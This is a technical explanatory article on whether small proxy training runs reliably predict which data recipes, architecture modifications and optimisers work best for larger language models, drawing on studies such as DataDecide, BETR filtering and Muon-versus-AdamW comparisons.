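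A benchmark is useful for choosing data if the recipes' scores are far apart compared with the noise between seeds. Suppose two recipes truly differ by 1 point. If each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a single pair of runs puts the worse recipe ahead about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, this happens about 36% of the time. MMLU was easy to predict mainly because its noise was low, and ARC Easy because the recipes' scores were widely spread.

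Changing the score can improve this ratio. Accuracy counts a question as correct only when the right answer is the most probable option. If a small model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 20%, its accuracy may not change, but the average probability of the right answer will reflect the improvement. At small scales, this likelihood-based score was at least as good a guide as accuracy on nearly every benchmark, and clearly better on five of the ten. On two coding benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, it raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%. With likelihood scores, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, MBPP and HumanEval were all more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target's compute, about what the 10-million-parameter models used.

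Scoring the small models by likelihood didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks unless Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models that way, and likelihood may not be what the researcher cares about. Accuracy was usually the better measure once the small models' compute approached the target model's. The total probability of all the answer options, including wrong ones, worked about as well as the probability of the correct one. These scores may therefore partly measure how much text on the subject the model was trained on. That is useful for ranking corpora, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer the questions.

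### What does a wrong choice cost?

At 80% decision accuracy, small runs put about 60 of the 300 pairs of recipes in the wrong order. Each recipe appears in 24 pairs, so on average about five of its comparisons are wrong. Magnusson and colleagues don't report how much accuracy a researcher would lose by choosing the worse recipe in those 60 pairs.

Some of these errors are probably between recipes that are nearly tied. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes on most benchmarks. The difference between two averages of three runs could then easily be off by 1.6 points, so even the large runs may not identify the better of two very similar recipes. Other errors could be serious, for example if a recipe only shows its strength in larger models, but decision accuracy counts both kinds equally.

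A more direct measure is *regret*, the difference in validation loss at the target scale between the best recipe and the best one the proxies recommended. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it for 23 recipes in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. When they trained the proxies with standard settings and took only the top few recommendations, the regret could exceed 0.25. By the scaling law with the newer constants, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would need about 11 times the compute to lower its loss by that much. The comparison is rough because the validation text came from the Pile and only some of the recipes did, so part of the regret may reflect how little the chosen text resembled the Pile.

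Larger models give a more reassuring picture. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, models with 7 billion parameters trained on nine versions of two web corpora, RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. Each version had one run of 140 billion tokens and another of 1.4 trillion. Some versions used a filter called BETR, which keeps the documents that most resemble a chosen set of benchmark questions. The scores are average accuracies on ten benchmarks:

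| Training text | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, no further filter | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| RefinedWeb, DCLM filter | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| RefinedWeb, BETR with 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| RefinedWeb, BETR with the ten test benchmarks | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| Nemotron-CC, no further filter | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Nemotron-CC, part labelled high-quality | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| Nemotron-CC, DCLM filter | 62.2 | 65.9 |
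| Nemotron-CC, BETR with 39 other benchmarks | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR with the ten test benchmarks | 64.6 | 67.5 |

The short runs put 32 of the 36 pairs in the right order. In the other four, choosing the wrong version would have lowered the final score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Scores from ten repeats of one short run had a standard deviation of 0.24. The short runs predicted the size of the benefit less well than the order, since the gap between the best and worst versions shrank from 8.6 points to 4.2 in the full runs. The short runs were also unusually similar to the full runs, with the same model size and a tenth of the tokens.

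The choice of benchmarks mattered more than these four errors. On RefinedWeb, BETR did best on the ten test benchmarks when it selected text resembling them. But the model trained on that text averaged 44.2 on the 39 other benchmarks, no better than a model trained on unfiltered text, while the version aimed at those 39 averaged 46.4. A researcher who looked only at the first ten would have picked the less broadly capable model, even with a larger proxy.

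### Agreement across very different corpora

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared ten training sets that differ from one another much more than most of the recipes in *DataDecide* do. Six came from existing collections: a general mixture, scientific preprints, academic articles, books, Wikipedia and Markdown files. Algorithms selected the other four, including one made up of the documents expected to do the most harm. The large models had 760 million parameters and the smallest proxies had about 40 million. All were trained on roughly the compute-optimal number of tokens.

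When the small models' losses were plotted against the large models' for each of six test sets, the points generally lay close to a straight line, so a training set that was bad for the small model was also bad for the large one. According to the main text, the small models in this comparison had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less compute than the large ones. The appendix lists 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute, which would still make the result impressive.

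On HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, the small models' accuracy was no better than chance, yet their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models. This fits with the gains from likelihood scores in *DataDecide*, since a model's loss can improve long before it ranks the correct answer first.

The agreement was weaker for SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering benchmarks, especially with the smallest proxies, which used about 370 times less compute than the large models. On most individual HellaSwag questions, the small and large models' losses rose and fell together from one training set to another, but on many SQuAD questions they did not.

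High correlations are easier to get when the training sets differ this much. At any size, a model trained only on Markdown files will do much worse on ordinary prose than one trained on a broad mixture, and a few extreme cases like this can produce a high correlation by themselves. Choosing between two filters for the same web crawl is harder, and ten training sets provide little evidence about differences that small.

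Khaddaj and colleagues also tested a finer choice, selecting individual documents from a pool of 80 million. Their method estimates how much each document would raise or lower the loss on a given task, then keeps the most helpful ones. They made the estimates with models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters and trained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. Every selection gave much better results than random text on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But the benefit began to shrink once the estimating model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, whereas results for whole training sets still agreed across much larger gaps in compute.

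The method also saves less compute than it appears to. By the paper's estimates, scoring all 80 million documents with the 125-million-parameter model takes about six times as much compute as training the 760-million-parameter model once. The method therefore makes more sense for target models much larger than any in the paper.

### Each recipe has its own best learning rate

Most of these experiments give every recipe the same hyperparameters at a given model size. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison unfair. In companies, one team often chooses the data and another then tunes the training settings for it. The data team should therefore look for the recipe that will be best after tuning, and a fixed learning rate can favour the wrong one.

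One study trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text, using two similar, plausible learning rates. The original corpus gave better validation loss and benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the higher rate. Each result was an average over three seeds.

Another example compared six blends of web text, each combining text that an automatic filter had rated better with text it had rated worse. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.003, the blend with 70% better-rated text looked best. When each blend was trained at its own best learning rate, the 50% blend was best, and the 70% blend's validation loss was more than 0.05 higher.

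A single training step shows how such reversals can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, H a matrix that describes how the validation loss curves, and η the learning rate. For plain gradient descent, one step changes the validation loss by approximately

change ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + ½η² · (gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training text pushes the model in the direction that helps on the validation text. The second accounts for curvature, which can make a long step overshoot. Because it grows with the square of η, it hardly matters when η is tiny but can decide the ranking when η is larger. In this invented example, recipe A points in a better direction but suffers more from curvature:

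| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, g_val · g | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Curvature, gᵀHg | 1,000 | 200 |
| Change in loss at η = 0.00001, in millionths | −9.95 | −7.99 |
| Change in loss at η = 0.001, in millionths | −500 | −700 |

Recipe A is better at the lower learning rate and recipe B at the higher one. They are equal at η = 0.0005, where A's advantage in direction offsets its disadvantage in curvature.

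Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which for language models typically means 0.00001 to 0.000001. To test this, they tuned their target models separately for each of the 23 recipes, choosing from six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the proxies' ranking and that of the tuned targets was below 0.75. With a tiny learning rate, the correlation between the rankings from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia rose above 0.95. If the recipes' losses are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision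 accuracy of about 78%, or about 56 wrong pairs out of 253, and 0.95 corresponds to about 90%, or about 25 wrong pairs.

The low learning rate also reduced the differences between seeds. Rankings were already reliable after 3,000 of 11,000 steps, and the proxies' batch size and weight decay made little difference when the learning rate was low. Regret shrank too, which suggests that much of the earlier loss of 0.25 came from badly chosen proxy settings.

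A mathematical argument also suggests that this should work across model sizes. Wang and colleagues analysed random-feature models, in which the early part of the network stays fixed at random values and training adjusts only the output weights. They proved that if such a model is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide model. Transformers also change their internal features during training, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't guarantee that it holds for them.

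At such a low learning rate, the proxy hardly learns, and its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. That loss is useful if the validation text represents what the target model should be good at. But most of the reported rankings use validation text from the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes are versions of the Pile, so resemblance to the Pile may be an unusually good guide here. However, the low rate also improved the rankings on most of the five downstream benchmarks, which is evidence that the gain doesn't come only from resemblance.

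The largest targets had 1 billion parameters, as in *DataDecide*. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, but a smaller test with 14 recipes and a 410-million-parameter target gave correlations above 0.85 at up to 160 tokens per parameter. No run repeated any text, and the method might miss harm from repetition because a model that barely learns can't overfit much.

The objection also applies to *DataDecide*, because its 1-billion-parameter models all used the same settings. If those settings suited some recipes better than others at every size, the proxies and targets would agree more than they would after tuning. The 80% figure therefore applies to developers who will use standard settings whatever the data. A group that plans to tune its large run could use Wang and colleagues' approach, or tune the learning rate for each recipe at proxy scale, which multiplies the compute needed for the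 small runs by the number of rates tried.

### Larger runs need looser filters

Even perfectly tuned small runs can lead to the wrong choice of filter, because how strict the filter should be depends on how much compute the final run will use. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. It compared training on a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the 10% that a popular filter rated highest.

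After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, average accuracy on 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered data than with the unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data was better. By then the model had trained on each filtered example about 35 times and each unfiltered one three or four times. Goyal and colleagues assume that an example's usefulness halves after a certain number of repetitions. Good examples start out more useful, but when there are few of them, each is repeated more often and loses its usefulness faster. At some point, a new mediocre example is more useful than repeating a good one.

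This explanation relies on repetition. The Apple study found a similar trend in language models that never read the same text twice. It used BETR to keep the top 3%, 10% or 30% of Nemotron-CC, or all of it, and fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. The best percentage of tokens to keep was approximately

F = 0.00004 · C^0.25

With RefinedWeb, the fit was F = 0.006 · C^0.14. The formulas give these percentages:

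| Training compute C (operations) | Nemotron-CC | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

With ten times the compute, the best share is 1.8 times as large for Nemotron-CC and 1.4 times as large for RefinedWeb. These exponents are rough because the study tried only four levels of filtering. The last two rows are extrapolations. For 10²³ operations on Nemotron-CC, 30% was predicted to be the best of the levels tested.

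*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* attributes the trend to larger models' ability to learn from noisier but more varied text. The two corpora may differ because a strict filter discards better text from Nemotron-CC than from RefinedWeb. Without filtering, Nemotron-CC gave higher scores than RefinedWeb, and it includes 1.9 trillion tokens of text that language models had rewritten. If its lower-ranked documents are more useful, there is less reason to keep discarding them as compute grows. The study doesn't test this explanation.

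The trend also depends on how the extra compute is used. The exponents above apply when model size and training data both grow. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share of Nemotron-CC grew only as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens, so ten times the data raised it by about a third. The best filter for a small model trained for a long time may therefore differ from the best filter for a larger model trained with the same total compute.

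Small proxy runs therefore always err toward filters that are too strict for the larger target run. A proxy with 10²⁰ operations would favour keeping about 4% of Nemotron-CC, while a target with 10²² would do better with 13%. Running the proxy with more seeds would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong filter. Repetition adds to the error. The top 3% of Nemotron-CC is only about 190 billion tokens, so a run of several trillion tokens would repeat them many times.

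### Can rankings hold while the best mixture moves?

Researchers also have to decide what share of the training text each source should supply. Small experiments seem to rank whole mixtures well. Sixteen of Wang and colleagues' 23 recipes were mixtures. Four varied the shares of arXiv papers and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, six left one source out of the Pile, and six were the blends of better- and worse-rated web text. The rank correlation across all 23 recipes was above 0.95, so most of the mixtures must have been close to their correct positions.

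A high overall correlation can hide errors among similar recipes. If the four arXiv and Stack Exchange recipes were next to each other in the ranking and came out in reverse order, the correlation would fall by only 0.01. Someone using the experiment to decide how much arXiv text to include would get the wrong answer despite the high correlation.

There is also good evidence that the best mixture can change with scale. In Zhou and colleagues' target runs, the best share of WikiText was about three quarters for the 30-million-parameter model but 15% for the 1.17-billion-parameter one, so choosing the mixture with a very small proxy would have led to far too much WikiText in the larger run. Loosening a filter also changes the mixture, by lowering the share of top-rated text, and the filtering results show a milder shift without any repeated data.

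Stable rankings and a moving optimum are compatible if the optimum moves only a short way. Suppose that the extra loss from a poor mixture is proportional to

(w − w*)²

where w is the share of one source and w* is its best share. Two mixtures change places only when w* moves past the point halfway between them. Consider 11 mixtures with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the source, and compare two possible shifts between proxy and target:

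| Best share in the proxy → target | Best of the 11 mixtures | Pairs that change order, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 31% → 39% | 30% → 40% | 4 |
| 76% → 15% | 80% → 10% or 20% (tied) | 45 |

With the first shift, the rank correlation is 0.96 and the decision accuracy is 93%, but the proxy still picks the wrong mixture. The mistake does little harm because the loss changes slowly near the optimum. Using 30% instead of 40% raises the loss by about 2% of the difference between the best and worst mixtures. The second shift is about as large as the one for WikiText, and it reverses most of the ranking.

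This example explains why studies of very different mixtures tend to find stable rankings, while studies that search for an exact best share find that it changes with scale. The example is simplified, since real loss curves aren't exact parabolas and mixtures usually have more than two sources. One small experiment is usually enough to rule out the worst mixtures. To set the share of a particular source, it is safer to run the same comparison at two or three proxy sizes, repeating data as often as the target run will, and check whether the best share keeps rising or falling as size increases.

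## Do better architectures and optimisers at small scale stay better?

A new architecture or optimiser that helps a small model may help a large one more, less or not at all. As with data recipes, the best learning rate can differ between methods, so training two methods with the same settings may favour one of them.

### Measuring an advantage in compute

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C ÷ 2, the gain is 2. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C), because it can change with scale.

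Scaling laws show when it does. Suppose that both methods have the same irreducible loss E, and that the old one follows L = E + K/C^γ and the new one L = E + K′/C^γ′. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (K/K′)^(1/γ′) · C^(1 − γ/γ′)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise the gain grows or shrinks steadily with scale. The table uses assumed values of 0.100 for the old method's exponent and 2 for the new method's starting gain.

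| New method's exponent | Gain at 1 unit of compute | At 100 units | At 10,000 units | At 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.110 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.095 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a 5% lower exponent turns a twofold saving into a slight loss. A researcher who tested only up to 10 units would see the gain fall from 2.0 to 1.8 and could easily mistake the drop for noise.

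### Most published modifications don't help

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor or had been developed in that same codebase, so the researchers suspected that many reported gains depend on details of the implementation. The study used models with about 220 million parameters and didn't test whether the gains hold in larger ones.

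Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, added the question of scale. They trained ten architectures with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, all on the same web text for the same number of steps. These are the pretraining losses of the standard transformer and three alternatives:

| Size (standard transformer's parameters) | Standard | Evolved Transformer | Gated feed-forward layers | Performer |
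|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| Small (60 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Base (223 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| Large (738 million) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | Not listed |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, was slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size and worse at all the others. Gated layers had lower loss than the standard transformer up to 738 million parameters and tied with it at 2.9 billion. The Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation of attention, fell further behind between the base and large sizes. The models in each row differ somewhat in parameters and compute, so small gaps mean little. The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, even though it wasn't the best architecture at every size.

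### The 2026 update

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a standard baseline and 19 modifications of it, each with 1.2 billion parameters and 23 billion training tokens. All 20 models used the same text and optimiser settings, and nearly the same compute. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Across three baseline runs with different seeds, this average had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Single benchmarks were much noisier. When they retrained the baseline on different hardware, the average moved by only 0.01 points, but one benchmark's score moved by 2.9.

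Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. But even if none of the 19 had any effect, there would be a 62% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, and only two improvements remained significant after it. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which moves one of the normalisation steps in each layer, gained 0.7.

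Even two may be too many, because the test treats the standard deviation as exactly known, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick with three seeds, and a test that allows for this uncertainty gave p = 0.005, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.0026. The worst failures are so large that the choice of test doesn't matter for them.

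Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications with 3 billion parameters, again on 23 billion tokens. (This also lowered the token-to-parameter ratio from about 19 to 8.) Training broke down for three of the 12. One of them was HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds that they tried. The other nine modifications changed the average score by these amounts:

| Modification | What it changes | Points at 1.2 billion | Points at 3 billion |
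|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Both QK-Norm and the feed-forward network's activation function | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Selective attention + QK-Norm | Both | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Selective attention | Lets some heads mask tokens for others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each part of a layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
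| Softpick | Removes below-average attention weights | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| ReLU² | Squares the feed-forward network's activations | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| AttnRes | Lets each layer mix the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid attention | Weighs each token independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

All seven modifications that helped the smaller model also helped the larger one, and the two that failed on the smaller model failed again. The ranking of the seven changed, though. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and only 7 of the 21 pairs were in the same order at both sizes. That is worse than guessing, but with seven methods and one larger run of each it could easily be chance. Including the baseline and the two failures, 31 of 45 pairs kept their order, a decision accuracy of 69%.

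All seven gains were bigger at 3 billion parameters. Part of the increase may be luck, because every comparison at that size used the same baseline run. If that run scored unusually low, all seven gains are overestimated. But the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation seen at 1.2 billion parameters, so the seven modifications probably help.

The most serious objection to the study is that Zhao and colleagues didn't tune any method separately. LayerScale, which starts by shrinking each layer's contribution to a ten-thousandth, lost 0.9 points here, but its inventors had tuned their other settings to suit it. HybridNorm may have suffered too. The 3-billion-parameter model was 1.5 times as wide as the smaller one, so the usual scaling rules would have cut its layers' learning rate by a third. Zhao and colleagues kept the rate the same, which makes a breakdown more likely.

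They reply that separate tuning would bring back the unequal treatment they wanted to remove. They also point out that Fedus and colleagues tried 25 groups of settings for an unsuccessful architecture, the Universal Transformer, and 23 of them still did worse than the baseline. That test covers only one architecture. The 2026 results are good evidence of how a modification performs in a standard recipe, but much weaker evidence of how well it could perform with its own settings.

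### Small differences in loss, large differences in accuracy

In standard attention, softmax turns the scores of earlier tokens into positive weights that add up to 1. Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight separately, without requiring the total to be 1. In Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, switching from softmax to sigmoid raised the validation loss by only about 2.4%, from 2.489 to 2.547, but average benchmark accuracy fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. AttnRes raised the loss by 13% but lowered accuracy by only 6 points, so a researcher who looked only at loss would have judged it far worse than sigmoid attention.

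Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same text have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, whatever their architecture. Earlier work supports this for many designs, but sigmoid attention is a clear exception, which is a problem for methods that rely on loss alone.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that without softmax the model can't concentrate on the one token it needs to look up. Their version also divides the weights by the length of the text, and most benchmark questions are much shorter than the 1,024-token passages they used to measure loss. This difference in length may also have hurt the model, which would be a simpler explanation, but they didn't test it. The mismatch between loss and accuracy occurred mostly with changes to how attention weighs tokens, so loss may still be a fair guide to other modifications.

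### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions, position encodings and normalisation from a small modern transformer, then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

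The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch to transformers from the older *LSTM*, gives a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was only 7.9×. (An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token.) Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers brings the total to about 76×, which still leaves a factor of about 290 missing.

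Gundlach and colleagues argue that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the missing gain, because its benefit grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the gain from those improvements seems roughly constant as compute grows.

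They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| All of them together | About 3,360 |

That would leave a factor of only 6.5 unexplained. But this extrapolates very far from small models. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Training the largest transformer on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times as large. The losses of 5.3 and 4.4 also come from very weak models; Zhao and colleagues' baseline reached 2.49, though with a different tokeniser and text.

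The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both architectures, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes could reduce the transformer's advantage. They also cite another estimate of the gain, 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ operations, which is hardly more than the 29 times they measured with far less compute. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the first two rows of the table still accounted for most of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the trend better than it supports the figure of 352.

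If they are right, small experiments will understate the benefits of some of the most important inventions. An architecture with a better scaling exponent could even perform worse at small scale, and a group that tests it only on small models would discard it.

### Do better optimisers lose their advantage?

Many papers have introduced optimisers claimed to train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten of these with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedup in tokens, so a speedup of 1.4 means AdamW would need 1.4 times as many to reach the same loss.

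Their tuning was unusually thorough. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this at several model sizes and training lengths, then fitted formulas that predict the best settings for larger models. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

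Poor baselines explained many of the large speedups claimed for new optimisers. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Adjusting only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, which matched the speedup claimed for the new optimisers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, including Muon, adjust each weight matrix as a whole, and their speedup fell from up to 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon also did no better than AdamW on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 after the longest training run compared with AdamW's 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

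A speedup of 1.1 is also easy to lose in practice. Even good implementations of these optimisers can use up to 10% more compute per step, which would cancel the gain.

The best optimiser also depends on training length. Muon was best at 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at 160. Comparing optimisers before their runs finish is risky too, because their loss curves can cross while the learning rate is falling. In *DataDecide*, by contrast, partly trained models were as useful for comparing data recipes as fully trained models that had used the same compute.

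### Is the optimiser or its settings to blame?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. Muon and two similar optimisers needed about 1.4 times less compute than AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser only on the smallest model, then used μP to set the learning rate for larger ones and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. When they kept the settings fixed, the advantage quickly disappeared.

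Muon needed both adjustments to keep its full advantage. The weight decay has to change because of how it interacts with the learning rate. Under μP, AdamW's learning rate falls as the model gets wider, so with a constant weight-decay setting the weights also shrink less at each step. Muon's learning rate for most matrices stays the same, so its shrinkage stays the same as well, and Qiu and colleagues found that this was too strong for wide models. (The usual μP rule would keep the shrinkage constant, but here the training data grew along with the model.)

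Wen and colleagues kept Muon's weight decay fixed across scales because their search had identified only the learning rate as a setting that needed to change. This could account for part of the decline they saw. Small errors matter because, by Qiu and colleagues' calculation, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), the group behind the first study, have since reached a similar view in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with this rule was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while ordinary Muon was again only about 1.1 times as fast. The best learning rate also changed less with width and depth, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4. In a single comparison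 at 8 billion parameters, the new version ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this comparison is much less reliable than the smaller ones.

Together, these studies suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks mostly because its settings stop suiting the model. Nobody has published an equally careful comparison well above 1.4 billion parameters. A reported gain can be partly real and partly the result of uneven tuning, as *Tune the Baseline First* (November 2026) found when testing a new weight-decay schedule for Muon on models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. Most of the gain disappeared once the constant schedule was tuned equally well, but the small remainder grew with model size.

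### When lower loss makes a worse starting point

Most language models go through further training after pretraining, so the optimiser that gives the lower pretraining loss may not give the best final model. For *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters with either Muon or AdamW, then carried out about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much worse it became at predicting its original training text.

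Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data. After fine-tuning, Muon also did better if there had been little pretraining data, learning more and forgetting less, but AdamW did better if there had been more. After fine-tuning on mathematical questions and answers, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter one.

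Those two points are much closer in total tokens, at 9.6 billion and 6 billion. Comparing optimisers at a constant token-to-parameter ratio can therefore give the wrong answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, Muon works better for the small model, which is trained on 0.6 billion tokens, but AdamW works better for the large one, which is trained on 12 billion. The exact crossover differed among the four fine-tuning datasets, but on all of them it came at a lower ratio in larger models.

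Li and colleagues' explanation is that Muon's predictions become comparatively fragile. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. They define

margin-to-spread ratio = (score of the correct token − average score of the wrong tokens) ÷ standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores

Fine-tuning changes all the scores, and a correct prediction is more likely to stay correct if this ratio is high. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining, while those trained with AdamW had it after long pretraining. Li and colleagues also proved a version of this for one training step in a much simpler model, a single matrix that stores pairs of facts, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW. That supports the explanation but doesn't show that it is the main cause in transformers. The largest models tested had 600 million parameters,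 so it is unknown whether the pattern holds at the scale of commercial models.

### Recovering a known answer with small models

Small experiments can sometimes settle a question about architecture. Lourie and colleagues tested this on the placement of *normalisation*, a step that rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. The original transformer normalised after adding each layer's output to the running total (*post-norm*). Most later models normalise only the layer's input (*pre-norm*):

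post-norm: new total = normalise(old total + layer(old total))

pre-norm: new total = old total + layer(normalise(old total))

Researchers took nearly three years to agree on pre-norm. A 2019 study found it better in most settings, but worse than post-norm for translation with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis settled the matter in 2020 by showing that pre-norm has better-behaved gradients at the start of training.

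Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. They tried 128 random hyperparameter combinations for pre-norm at each size. For post-norm, they tried about 512 at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. By their figures, all of this took about as much compute as four or five runs at 1 billion parameters.

Post-norm was harder to tune, even with the larger search. Good combinations became much more common as pre-norm models grew, but only slightly more common for post-norm, where many combinations still clustered around a poor loss. Lourie and colleagues also checked their assumption that lower loss means greater ability. On several benchmarks that small models can handle, both architectures followed the same trend of higher accuracy at lower loss. Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes they trained.

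Which architecture is better beyond those sizes depends on the irreducible loss. If each architecture has its own value, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-norm becomes better, but if both share one value, pre-norm stays ahead. Both versions of the fit predicted the results for the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so these data don't show which is right. There is some reason to prefer the shared value, since in theory the irreducible loss depends on the text and not on the model. But a fitted value also includes the loss from anything an architecture can't learn at any size, and this could differ between the two.

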